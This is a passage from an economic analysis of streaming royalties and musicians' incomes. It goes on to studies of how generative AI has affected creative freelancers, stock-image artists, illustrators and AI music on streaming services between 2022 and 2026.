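Under the usual system, £5.60 of the folk fan's money goes to a star the fan never played. But if the folk fan had been the one who listened all day, the trio would receive £12.60 under the usual system and less under a user-centric one. A user-centric system helps artists whose fans listen relatively little, and those artists are not always obscure.

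It also adds no money. Even if it doubled the income of every artist outside the top 1 percent, the average such artist's UK streams would bring in only about £1,090 a year, to be shared among everyone with a claim on the recording and the song.

### What the streams were worth to artists

The Competition and Markets Authority used the accounts of the three largest record companies to estimate that 12 million UK streams a year earned an artist about £12,000. These companies' British artists earned more than half of their streaming income abroad, so a typical artist with that many UK streams might have earned twice as much worldwide, which a band would have had to split among its members.

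Very few artists did that well. The three companies' 21,882 British artists earned £47.2 million from UK streams in 2021, an average of about £2,200. The 387 largest earned £38.6 million of that, leaving an average of about £400 for each of the others. The figures include artists who no longer had a contract but still earned something from old recordings.

Even these sums overstate what artists received in a given year. A record company usually pays an advance when it signs an artist, then keeps the artist's royalties until they have covered the advance and the recording costs. In one of the authority's examples, an artist receives a £50,000 advance, spends about £15,700 on recording and has a million UK streams a month. The company pays that artist nothing more until the sixth year.

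Spotify publishes the most recent figures on how many artists reach each level of royalties. The table is from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026).

| Royalties from Spotify in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 3.3 times |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 3.5 times |
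| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 3.2 times |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 3.3 times |
| Over $5 million | 50 | 230 | 4.6 times |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 | 8 times |

Spotify (2026) presents these numbers as proof of "a wider path for artists everywhere". The company has an interest in that conclusion, since musicians have long accused it of underpaying them. The counts still show that many more artists generate moderate sums, and the 100,000th-highest earner rose from about $350 in 2015 to more than $7,300 in 2025. Inflation pushed some artists past each threshold, but it cannot explain a threefold increase in the counts.

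These sums include songwriting royalties and the record company's share, so artists take home less. Recordings account for three-quarters of UK streaming payments. At that share, an artist on the large companies' average royalty of 26 percent would be due about $2,000 from $10,000, before repaying any advance. An artist who released the music independently might keep most of the $10,000.

*Louder & Clearer 2026* (2026), an analysis by Infinite Catalog, a royalty-accounting firm that works for independent labels, reaches a gloomier conclusion from the same data. It estimates that the share of Spotify's payments going to artists who generated less than $1 million fell by 3.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, equal to about $390 million of the $11 billion paid in 2025. Most of that share went to the 80 artists who generated more than $10 million. These amounts are approximate because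 Spotify publishes the number of artists in each earnings band, not the total paid to them. The lower and middle bands recovered a little in 2025, perhaps because Spotify had removed 75 million spam tracks.

The firm's other headline figure, a 3.7 percent fall in the average per artist since 2022, is weaker evidence because newcomers who have just passed $1,000 pull the average down even when every established artist earns more.

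### Cheap music for playlists

Many people stream music in the background while they work or sleep, and choose a playlist for its mood without noticing who is playing. For these listeners, one competent pianist is a good substitute for another, so a service can use whichever recording costs it least.

The journalist Liz Pelly described how Spotify did this in *The Ghosts in the Machine*, published in Harper's Magazine in December 2024. Through a programme called Perfect Fit Content internally, Spotify got tracks from production companies on cheaper terms. These companies hired musicians to record the tracks, often released the tracks under invented names, and commonly required the musicians to give up some of their royalty rights. Pelly reported that by 2023 more than 150 playlists consisted almost entirely of this music, including ones for sleep and cocktail jazz. Spotify had earlier denied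 creating fake artists.

The commissioned tracks took playlist places that might have gone to jazz trios and ambient composers recording under their own names. Muzak had offered hotels a similar deal in the 1930s. In both cases musicians still got some work, but a few of them supplied music for a very large number of listeners. Nobody seems to have measured how much income other musicians lost. The same playlists would later suit AI-made tracks, which need no session players.

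### Badly paid, but not clearly shrinking

Most musicians earned their money from sources other than streaming, so streaming royalties are a poor guide to whether they could make a living. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues surveyed more than 700 British musicians about their income in 2019, before the pandemic closed concert halls. On average, streaming supplied 6 percent of their income from music, while live performance and teaching supplied most of it.

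The survey found that:

- 47 percent earned less than £10,000 from music, and 62 percent earned £20,000 or less;
- among musicians with no other income, 43 percent earned £20,000 or less and 36 percent earned more than £30,000;
- the median was £20,160 for men and £13,057 for women;
- the median was £51,816 for artists signed to one of the largest record companies and £12,944 for those who released their own music.

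A middle tier therefore existed in 2019, but its members were often poorly paid. Industry bodies helped circulate the survey, so the respondents may not be typical of British musicians.

The evidence that the middle was shrinking is much weaker. Of the survey respondents who were earning from music before 2015, 40 percent said their income had since risen and 32 percent said it had fallen. Respondents were not asked to adjust for inflation, and the survey could not reach people who had given up music. In the United States, musicians made up 0.13 percent of employees in 2016, about the same share as in 1970, according to a passage from Krueger's book in Economist Writing Every Day's *Rockonomics Highlights* (2024). As with the census counts of the 1930s, this does not prove that musicians' pay held up.

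Krueger based his claim that the middle had dropped out on shares of revenue. In his American data, the bottom 95 percent of acts' share of ticket sales fell from 38 percent in 1982 to 16 percent in 2003. Their combined revenue would still have risen if total sales grew more than about 2.4 times, but changes in Pollstar's coverage make it hard to judge whether they did.

His 2018 survey of 1,227 American musicians suggests that ordinary performers earned little from concerts. Among those with any income from live performance, the median for the year ranged from $4,000 for players of Christian music to $10,000 for players of jazz, blues or country. Over 60 percent of the sample came from the client list of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in need, so the medians for all American musicians were probably somewhat higher.

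## How generative AI differs from recording as a technology

A record company in 1942 could press a million copies of a song cheaply, but it had to hire musicians again for the next song. Generative AI makes the next song cheap too, because a user can type a description and the software produces a new recording without a singer, a band or a studio. The performers did their part earlier, when they made the recordings used to train the software. Suno told a court that building its system meant showing the model "tens of millions of recordings", Scientific American reports.

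During training, software makes small changes to a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output resembles the example recordings. The company keeps the weights and no longer needs the recordings to make a song.

| | Recording | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What became cheap | Another copy of a performance | A new work |
| Performers needed for the next work | A singer or band | None |
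| What performers supply | A session for each record | Mainly past work, as training material |
| Workers most exposed | People who played live in theatres and bars | People who make music, pictures or text to order |
| Whose work reaches more customers | The performer on the record | Usually no particular performer's |
| What a strike can stop | New records by bands and orchestras | New training material |

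### Who loses work and who can claim payment

Sound film put thousands of theatre musicians out of work and gave a few hundred others well-paid studio jobs. Generative AI competes first with studio work. The music theorist Christopher White told Scientific American that most jobs writing advertising jingles and podcast themes are "probably going to go away". Wedding bands face less new competition because their customers could already play records instead.

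Working out whom to pay is also harder with generative AI. A record has a specific set of players, even if companies often lost the list. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation* gives the example of a songwriter who cannot afford a session musician and uses an AI bassist. The songwriter keeps the copyright in the song, but the bass line draws on many bassists, and there is no established way to divide a payment among them.

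Imitating a musician's style used to require another performer. *The Petrillo complications* (Seth's Blog, 2026) describes how the rapper Pitbull wanted a harmonica part in the style of Lee Oskar for his song "Timber". Another player, Paul Harrington, recorded it for $1,000. Oskar sued Sony, which settled, and he is now credited as a co-writer. If Pitbull had used an AI harmonica, Harrington would not have earned even the $1,000.

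Copyright gives creators only partial protection against generative AI. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists for the US Copyright Office, explains the usual economic case for copyright. The first copy of a work is expensive to make and later copies are cheap, so without legal protection, copiers would undercut the creator before she recovered her costs. But an AI song can undercut a musician without copying any particular song of hers.

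### Applying the two superstar conditions

Superstar effects arise when one performer can serve a huge market and customers find other performers a poor substitute. Generative AI clearly lets the company that owns the model serve a huge market, but it does the same for a human star only if the software carries something of hers, such as her voice, to more people. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Holly Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza, for example, released AI models of their voices for others to use in return for about half the royalties.

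The second condition depends on what listeners care about. In the earlier ten-town example, the star sold recordings to 8,000 people at 20 cents each and earned $1,600. Suppose software offers those listeners new songs at 1 cent. If they would pay only 5 cents extra to hear her, she can charge at most 6 cents, and her income falls to $480. If they would pay 30 cents extra because she is a person they follow, she can still charge 20 cents.

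Labeling AI music may determine which of these happens. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) argues that telling listeners when music is AI-made may protect artists. But it notes that the European Union's AI Act does not require a label on AI lyrics or backing tracks if a human keeps final control.

### Four predictions about creative incomes

Economists and other writers have drawn four conclusions about who will gain and who will lose. More than one could prove right, in different markets or at different times.

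| Prediction | Conditions | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes lower the pay of ordinary and good workers alike | AI work is about as good as skilled people's, and buyers don't care who made it | Skilled freelancers' rates fall, and so does the top earners' share of income |
| Scarce attention favours known names | People find it hard to sort through new works and like what others like | Established artists' share of the audience rises, and fewer newcomers break through |
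| The tools help weaker workers most | The worker remains necessary, and demand grows with output | Weaker workers' earnings rise towards those of better ones |
| Model and platform owners take the gains | Few companies compete, and creators cannot withhold anything they need | Owners' profits grow while creators' share of spending falls, even for stars |

### Cheap substitutes

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) take the first prediction furthest in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*. They warn that even artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once software can generate very cheap substitutes. A distinctive style has usually protected an artist's income because imitators also needed skill and time.

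In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) expect the best human creators to survive and those in the middle to disappear. In their model, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality, while AI work costs almost nothing but cannot exceed a certain quality. For example, if human work of quality *q* costs *q*² dollars and AI can produce anything up to quality 5 for $1, then AI is cheaper for work above quality 1 and up to quality 5, and only humans can produce anything better.

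| Quality of human work | Cost | Extra cost over AI work | Extra cost per point of extra quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $36 | $35 | $35 |
| 7 | $49 | $48 | $24 |
| 10 | $100 | $99 | About $20 |

Customers willing to pay a person get poor value from work that is only slightly better than the software's, so human creators disappear from the quality range just above what AI can produce. As models improve, this gap moves up. If AI matched the best human work, the stars would lose their advantage too.

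The paper also simulates a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The simulation cannot show that some creators will survive, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some but not all would. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes a similar gap, with low pay for intermediate skill and good pay for advanced expertise, but it too assumes this pattern to study its effects on education.

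Paisley (2026), in *AI and the Future of Artistic Labor*, predicts a "barbell" in theatre, with a few stars, many amateurs using AI and few professionals in between. He also warns that if producers can get competent sound design from software, junior designers will lose their jobs and the training that would have produced a great designer fifteen years later.

### Scarce attention

AI can multiply the number of songs without giving anybody more hours to listen. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) suggests that a flood of material makes reliably good work harder to find. A listener who doesn't want to search can choose a musician she already knows. A song generated for one listener also cannot offer the pleasure of sharing a favourite with other people, which Ormerod describes in *The economics of superstars*, as Moshe Adler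 does.

Famous performers may also use generative AI to reach more people. The Economist's *How artificial intelligence will transform fame* predicted in 2023 that AI would make the biggest celebrities bigger by putting them "in all markets, in all formats, at all times".

When more works share a fixed pool of money, the average payment per work also falls. *After One-Click Video* (2026) cites a 2022 report of a creator whose pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people shared a platform's fund. It also cites a 2018 study in which the top 3 percent of YouTube channels took more than 85 percent of views. Both figures predate the surge in AI video, so they show that the mechanism exists but not that AI has strengthened it.

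There is also evidence against this prediction. MIDiA Research's *The next era of entertainment* reports complaints in the entertainment industry that the market is now too fragmented to create a superstar. Those complaints are compatible with the prediction, since a flood of new work could protect existing stars like Taylor Swift while keeping new ones from emerging. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that the number of modestly used books rose as AI books multiplied, which is harder to explain.

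### Help for weaker workers

A tool that supplies a missing skill should most help people who lack it. A songwriter who plays no instrument can produce a full-band arrangement, while a good arranger mainly saves some time. RF Berlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* summarises a model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle in which poorer groups gain more from generative AI on average than richer ones, the reverse of the pattern in earlier technical change. The model covers the whole economy, and workers in general may benefit even if illustrators do not.

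However, better work does not guarantee better pay. If every weak songwriter improves at once, buyers have more good songs to choose from and can pay less for each. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found this pattern among jobs in the city. Jobs with weak competition gained from AI, but the gain vanished as competition grew. The gap between workers might then narrow mainly because the better ones earn less, as in the first prediction.

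The tools could also widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced musicians. In Hidalgo-Pérez's model in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (2026), the benefit depends on how much the user already knows and how much effort it takes to supervise the software. An experienced producer immediately hears a mistake in an AI bass part that a beginner may miss. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Lutes's argument that AI tools may increase the variation in creative output, so the best work stands out more.

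### Returns to the owners

A hit record made money for both the record company and the singer, while a song generated with Suno makes money for Suno, which reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more generally that AI lets equipment do what workers did, so a larger share of output may go to the owners of the systems, data and computers.

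Some of the high pay for rare talent now goes to people who build the models. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at the leading laboratories.

Whether owners keep the gains depends on competition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares its own model of an AI monopoly with one by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, in which a powerful AI supplier's pricing affects the wages of the workers AI displaces. If several companies offered equally good song generators, they would have to cut their prices, and listeners would get most of the benefit. But this competition would not raise musicians' pay the way competition between television stations raised performers' pay in Koenig's study, because an AI company needs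 no performers to make its next song.

### Live performance and new kinds of work

People might use the money they save on recorded music to hear musicians in person. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the US economic research group EIG, makes the best case for this. Restaurants still hire pianists more than a century after the player piano appeared, and bars pay bad bands even though customers could hear the greatest recordings almost for free. According to the essay, the United States has more than 200,000 employed musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. The essay also argues that people buy more personal service as they grow richer, so growth from AI would increase demand for it.

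A reader replied that since 1900 the US population had grown more than four and a half times but the number of musicians only two and a half times, leaving about half as many musicians per person. The essay concedes that lower costs can outweigh the appeal of a human performer, as they did with cinema musicians.

Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, uses photography as his precedent. Cameras took over portraiture in the mid-nineteenth century, and many portrait painters lost their living. Painters then turned to what cameras could not do, and Impressionism and later movements followed. Imas expects people to keep paying for the artist's story as well as the work. His example shows that an art can flourish after a machine takes over part of it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to the people displaced, since a portrait painter who lost his clients in the 1850s did not benefit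 from Cubism half a century later.

New kinds of creative work are already appearing. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi uses Suno to generate snippets in the style of different eras and uses them in his tracks in place of samples from old records. In film, directors, editors and animators are taking on parts of one another's jobs. According to the IEEE article, such generalists usually earn less than specialists, and combining roles often means fewer jobs.

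Extra demand for live performance would also help some creative workers much more than others. A singer can give concerts, but a jingle composer or stock illustrator has no obvious way to perform live. The optimistic case would be stronger if people who lost studio or commissioned work were making up that income through performances or new kinds of work.

### Petrillo's argument and training data

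James Petrillo compared a musician who made records to an iceman asked to make refrigerators. The equivalent argument today is that creators who let AI companies train on their work are building their own replacement.

His reasoning about individual incentives applies well to generative AI. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a model of licensing for AI music, assumes that a creator's independent income shrinks as other people license their catalogues and the AI improves. Suppose a musician earns $10,000 a year independently. She would refuse $7,000 for a licence that replaced this income. Once AI trained on other musicians' work has cut her earnings to $6,000, she would accept. If every musician is in her position, they all end up with $7,000, though they could have kept $10,000 by refusing together.

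Generative AI differs from recording in whether musicians could consent. Members of Petrillo's union knew they were making records and could stay away from the studio. Artists and record companies say that Suno trained on their recordings without permission, and Suno argues that the training was fair use, which doesn't require permission. Many musicians could not have refused, because a record company owned the recording. Lutes points out that musicians and record companies may want different things, since a company may welcome a cheaper way to make music.

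A strike also cannot take back old work. Record companies had stockpiles in 1942 and 1948, but these contained only finished songs, so the companies ran short of new hits. A trained model can keep producing new songs. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* compares training to baking a cake, because nobody can take the eggs back out. A speaker quoted by Apollon (2026) concludes that any remedy must include something retroactive, because nobody will "really untrain these systems".

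Organising a refusal would also be harder. The AFM could call nearly every good instrumentalist in the country out on strike, but training material comes from so many people that Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, considers negotiation between rights holders and the makers of large models impossible. AI companies can also do without most individual creators. In a mathematical model by Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, AI output eventually stops depending on any single work, unless people keep producing works that are extremely unlike earlier ones. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that artists on the illustration site Pixiv who faced more competition from AI cut their uploads more, but these artists acted separately, which puts much less pressure on an AI company than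 a strike.

Creators can still withhold future work, which may give them more leverage than it seems. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, describe a "curse of precision" in which people rely on a good model, their work becomes more alike, and later models trained on that work get worse. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) notes that audiences are biased against AI work that lacks originality, and that AI work tends to lack it in new fields with little past material. A refusal to supply new work might therefore hurt AI companies eventually, whereas the 1942 recording ban stopped new band recordings on its first day.

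### When payment increases displacement

A creator's threat to withdraw can matter more than a payment for training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of a weaker and a stronger creator alongside the output of an AI trained on both. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. If the platform pays nothing for data, it must leave the weaker creator enough sales to make staying worthwhile. If it has to share its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform raises the price of human work and moves customers to AI.

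The table puts invented values into the paper's formulas. There are 100 possible customers, AI work costs $5 in both cases, and creators receive half of any revenue the platform shares.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $2.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 35 | 30 | 5 |
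| AI customers | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| Weaker creator's income | $18.75 | $15.00 | $118.75 |
| Stronger creator's income | $43.75 | $45.00 | $132.50 |
| Platform's income | $62.50 | $360.00 | $251.25 |

Paying both creators makes them much richer, but they sell almost none of their work. It doesn't make the AI better or cheaper. In this example the platform would rather not pay, so a law would have to require it. Customers are worse off because human work costs more and the AI is priced at the most they would be willing to pay. This matters to any union that must choose between money and jobs. The AFM's royalty also brought in money without keeping records off the air.

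The large incomes depend on generous assumptions. Only two creators share the AI revenue, and the platform pays them the same percentage of it as it does of ordinary sales. With thousands of creators, each would receive far less, and the platform would lose little if one left. The model also assumes that a creator can hurt the platform by withdrawing her work, either because a licence expires or because the AI needs a steady supply of new material. A company that can keep using its trained AI after a creator leaves has no such reason to protect her sales, whether it pays her or not.

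## What generative AI has done to creative jobs and pay, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the text generator ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after image generators such as Midjourney appeared. The song generators Suno and Udio followed in early 2024. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that these tools have taken work from freelance writers and translators and from people who sell stock images. There is little evidence that they have cost musicians much streaming income, even though AI tracks make up half of one streaming service's new music on some days.

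Most of the evidence comes from online marketplaces, which record each contract or sale. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that ordinary employment reacts more slowly because contracts are rigid and most jobs combine many tasks. For example, an employer who uses AI for first drafts may still need a staff copywriter to attend meetings and deal with clients, while a client who only wanted the draft can stop hiring a freelancer at once.

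### Freelancers on Upwork

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. The data cover 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang ranked categories of work by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model can do. Translation ranked near the top, and audio and music production ranked at the bottom. They then compared changes in the exposed categories with changes in the unexposed ones.

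| Most exposed categories, relative to unexposed ones | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | Down 7.0% | Down 9.6% |
| Contracts of freelancers with strong profiles, relative to those with weak ones | Down 6.2% | Down 10.3% |
| Contracts of expensive freelancers, relative to cheap ones | Down 3.2%, but the true change could be zero | Down 7.9% |

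The losses were still growing more than three years after ChatGPT came out. More than half of the quarterly counts were zero, so the study added one to every count before taking logarithms, which makes the percentages approximate.

To decide who had a strong profile, Siddiq and Zhang built a model that predicted each freelancer's contracts from their hourly rate, education, work history, client ratings and self-description. They separated the hourly rate's contribution to each prediction from that of the rest of the profile. They then classed as strong the half of freelancers whose profiles had helped them most before ChatGPT.

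To illustrate what the second row of the table measures, suppose strong freelancers had twice as many contracts as weak ones in every category before ChatGPT. If they still have twice as many in unexposed categories but only 1.8 times as many in translation, the strong translators' advantage has fallen by 10 percent.

Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization. Clients who expect AI to bring everyone's work up to a similar standard have less reason to pay for a better freelancer, so they choose a cheaper one. But the weaker freelancers don't seem to have gained work overall. If both halves were about equally exposed, the figures for the last year imply that contracts fell by roughly 14 percent for the strong half and 4 or 5 percent for the weak half. This fits better with the prediction that cheap substitutes hurt good and ordinary workers alike than with the prediction that AI tools mainly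 help the weaker ones.

The study counts contracts, so it does not show how much anyone earned. It also shows little about the very top of the market, because the strong half is too large a group to single out the stars. The ranking measures exposure to language models, so it treats music production as safe even though song generators now compete with it. If those generators have taken work from Upwork's music producers, the study understates the losses in other categories.

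*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, found that 21 used generative AI and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand. A graphic designer in the study said that AI can make a logo in 15 minutes that used to take three to five days. A designer who works that fast can serve many more clients, but so can competitors, and clients can make logos themselves.

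### The first studies of ChatGPT's effects

The early results were smaller. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. In writing, editing and proofreading, the number of jobs per month fell 2 percent and monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent, relative to less exposed work. The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on the site, so few can have made their whole living there, and the loss came to roughly $10 a month.

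A strong work history did not protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues measured quality by past earnings, past performance, hourly rates and the skill required in earlier jobs, and found some signs that the best freelancers lost more than the others. The later Upwork results also suggest this.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* counted the jobs that clients advertised in another large data set from a freelancing platform and found a much bigger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21 percent relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. The fall for image-creation jobs was 17 percent, according to the summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

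Some of the difference may come from freelancers giving up. Suppose 50 freelancers share 100 jobs, or two each. If the number of jobs falls to 79 and ten freelancers leave, the remaining 40 still have almost two each. A study that follows only the people who stayed would find hardly any loss. Both Upwork studies have this weakness because neither could include people who had closed their accounts. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell after ChatGPT's release, though demand fell faster.

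The same review describes a study by Qiao and colleagues in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average after ChatGPT's release. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises a finding by Teutloff and colleagues that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs.

Skill did help in work that AI assists. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine-learning programming but fell for novices in the same fields. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, similarly distinguishes freelancers who sell a standard service from those who sell complex expertise. AI can therefore give experienced programmers an advantage while removing the one experienced translators had. In creative work, skill probably helps more when the client wants someone to take responsibility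 for a larger project than when the client wants only a finished text or picture.

### Whether AI or a slump caused the losses

These comparisons rule out a general slump in freelance hiring as the cause, but a slump that happened to hit writers and translators hardest would still look like an effect of AI.

Two findings make it unlikely that a coincidental slump is the whole explanation. Hui and colleagues repeated their analysis for design, image and art jobs after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out several months before ChatGPT. Jobs fell 2.1 percent and earnings 5.2 percent, almost the same as for writers. A coincidental slump would have had to hit both groups, each just after the release of AI that could do its work. In the longer Upwork study, the importance of freelancers' profiles had followed similar trends in exposed and unexposed categories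 before ChatGPT, although the importance of price had already begun to shift slightly.

Hui and colleagues cite research by Yilmaz and others showing that Google's machine translation had already reduced translators' employment before 2022. Losses since then add to that older decline, so comparing translators' incomes in, say, 2015 and 2025 would overstate the effect of generative AI.

### Stock images before and after AI

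An image marketplace offers a cleaner test because it admitted AI images on a known date and only for some subjects. The marketplace, one of the largest sellers of stock images (ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license), announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images if the artists labelled them. For legal reasons, it continued to ban them in markets where pictures contain brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses the banned markets as a comparison group, and *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates.

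| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Up 78% | Up 136% |
| Total sales | Up 39% | Up 82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | Fell substantially | Down 28% |
| Active artists, all kinds | Up 88% | Up 47% |
| Active artists not using AI | Down 23% | Down 29% |

The estimates of market growth changed greatly between the two versions, so they are less reliable than the estimates of how many artists left. In both versions, though, customers bought more pictures while artists who did not use AI sold fewer. By the newer figures, a market that once sold 100 human-made images would now sell 72 of those and about 110 AI images.

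The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so price differences cannot explain the shift. Artists receive 33 percent of the net price each time a customer licenses an image. They could not cut their prices to keep customers, as a freelancer on Upwork might, so those who lost sales had to accept a lower income, make more images or leave.

Sales of human-made images and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales per remaining artist stayed about the same. The artists who stayed may still have lost sales. Goldberg reports that the quality of human-made images rose 2 percent, probably because weaker artists left. If the 29 percent of artists who left had made only 10 of every 100 sales, for example, the others would have gone from 90 sales to 72, a loss of a fifth.

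Some subjects gave artists more protection than others. Goldberg and Lam found smaller losses of human-made work among pictures of identifiable people, which need the person's written consent. That consent is harder to obtain for a face generated by AI. In small, specialised markets, production went almost entirely to AI, but Goldberg has since found human artists moving into niches to avoid competition. A niche that AI users have not yet noticed may protect them, but probably not for long.

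This evidence is the closest modern parallel to the invented example of the ten towns, in which some performers lose their living while customers gain. One important difference is that the new sales went to many newcomers using AI rather than to a star photographer, and the marketplace took a share of each sale.

### Illustrators who posted less

Artists on Pixiv, a website for Japanese-style illustrations and comics, mostly post their work for free and earn money from subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics. The share was lower for comics because early generators struggled to keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

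Kim and colleagues used that difference to measure the effect on artists who did not use AI. Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists. Those who linked to pages where they sold work cut theirs by 14.3 percent. The most prolific 1 percent cut their uploads disproportionately, so studies of only very active artists may exaggerate the average effect.

Uploads are a poor measure of income, and an artist may post less because she objects to AI or fears that someone will train a model on her pictures. But viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, and an artist with fewer interested viewers has fewer potential buyers. Uploads and bookmarks fell further for artists who drew characters from the franchises where AI pictures were most common. General anger about AI would not easily explain that difference.

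The Pixiv illustrators facing the most AI competition avoided the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and spread their work over more franchises, so someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto. Fewer than 0.5 percent of established artists adopted AI as a tool. The people who gained from the generator were therefore mostly newcomers, as in the stock-image market.

Professional artists cannot always avoid AI by refusing to use it. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey, found that most respondents strongly disliked generative AI and did not use it in their own practice. Clients and employers still brought it into their work. One 3D artist avoided image generators, but clients sent AI pictures as the starting point for commissions. An artist in this position still has paid work, but whoever used to sketch the first ideas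 may have less.

### No clear fall in official earnings data

American official data do not show the losses that appear on freelance platforms. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models, using 2017 to 2024 data from a government survey of employers and a household survey that includes the self-employed. It finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, and some estimates show a small rise. Some estimates, but not all, show slower employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023.

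Working hours changed more clearly than earnings. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more drafting, experimenting and coordinating without higher average pay. If they are working longer for the same income, their hourly pay has fallen, which annual earnings would not show.

His result is good evidence that artists' pay did not suddenly collapse in the first year after ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about the years since, when the Upwork losses grew. The comparison may also miss competition from other kinds of AI. An illustrator's work can rank low for exposure to language models even though image generators do it well. If image generators lowered pay in the occupations classed as unexposed as much as ChatGPT lowered it in the exposed ones, pay would fall equally in both groups and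 the estimated effect would be zero.

Freelance platforms are also a small part of creative employment, so work there can fall sharply while national creative employment changes little. The official figures and the Upwork figures are compatible if AI has so far replaced separate small jobs more than staff posts. Sound film, by contrast, replaced musicians' staff posts first.

### Half the uploads, little of the listening

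The French streaming service Deezer has used software to identify fully AI-generated songs since January 2025. AI tracks made up 18 percent of its daily uploads in April 2025, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. TIME's *AI slop is threatening musicians* (2026) gives 34 percent for November 2025, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports about 44 percent in the spring of 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the share passed half on the busiest days and about 90,000 AI tracks arrived daily.

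Listeners play very few of the AI tracks. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) made the first large study of AI music on Spotify, which has far more users than Deezer. They matched 40.7 million tracks released since January 2024 with Deezer's labels, then estimated royalties from play counts. The table puts their results beside the latest figures from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement from October.

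| Measure | AI-made share |
|---|---|
| Deezer's new uploads, busiest days | Over 50% |
| Deezer's streams | 1 to 3% |
| Spotify's new releases, one week in November 2025 | Over 40% |
| Spotify's royalties, January to May 2026 | About 0.3% |

Deezer says up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that people or software inflated the count to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams. That range includes the Spotify estimate, even though Deezer removes AI music from its recommendations and Spotify does not.

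During the first five months of 2026, 92.7 percent of AI tracks on Spotify had fewer than 1,000 plays, compared with 67.5 percent of human-made tracks. A track needs at least 1,000 plays to earn royalties.

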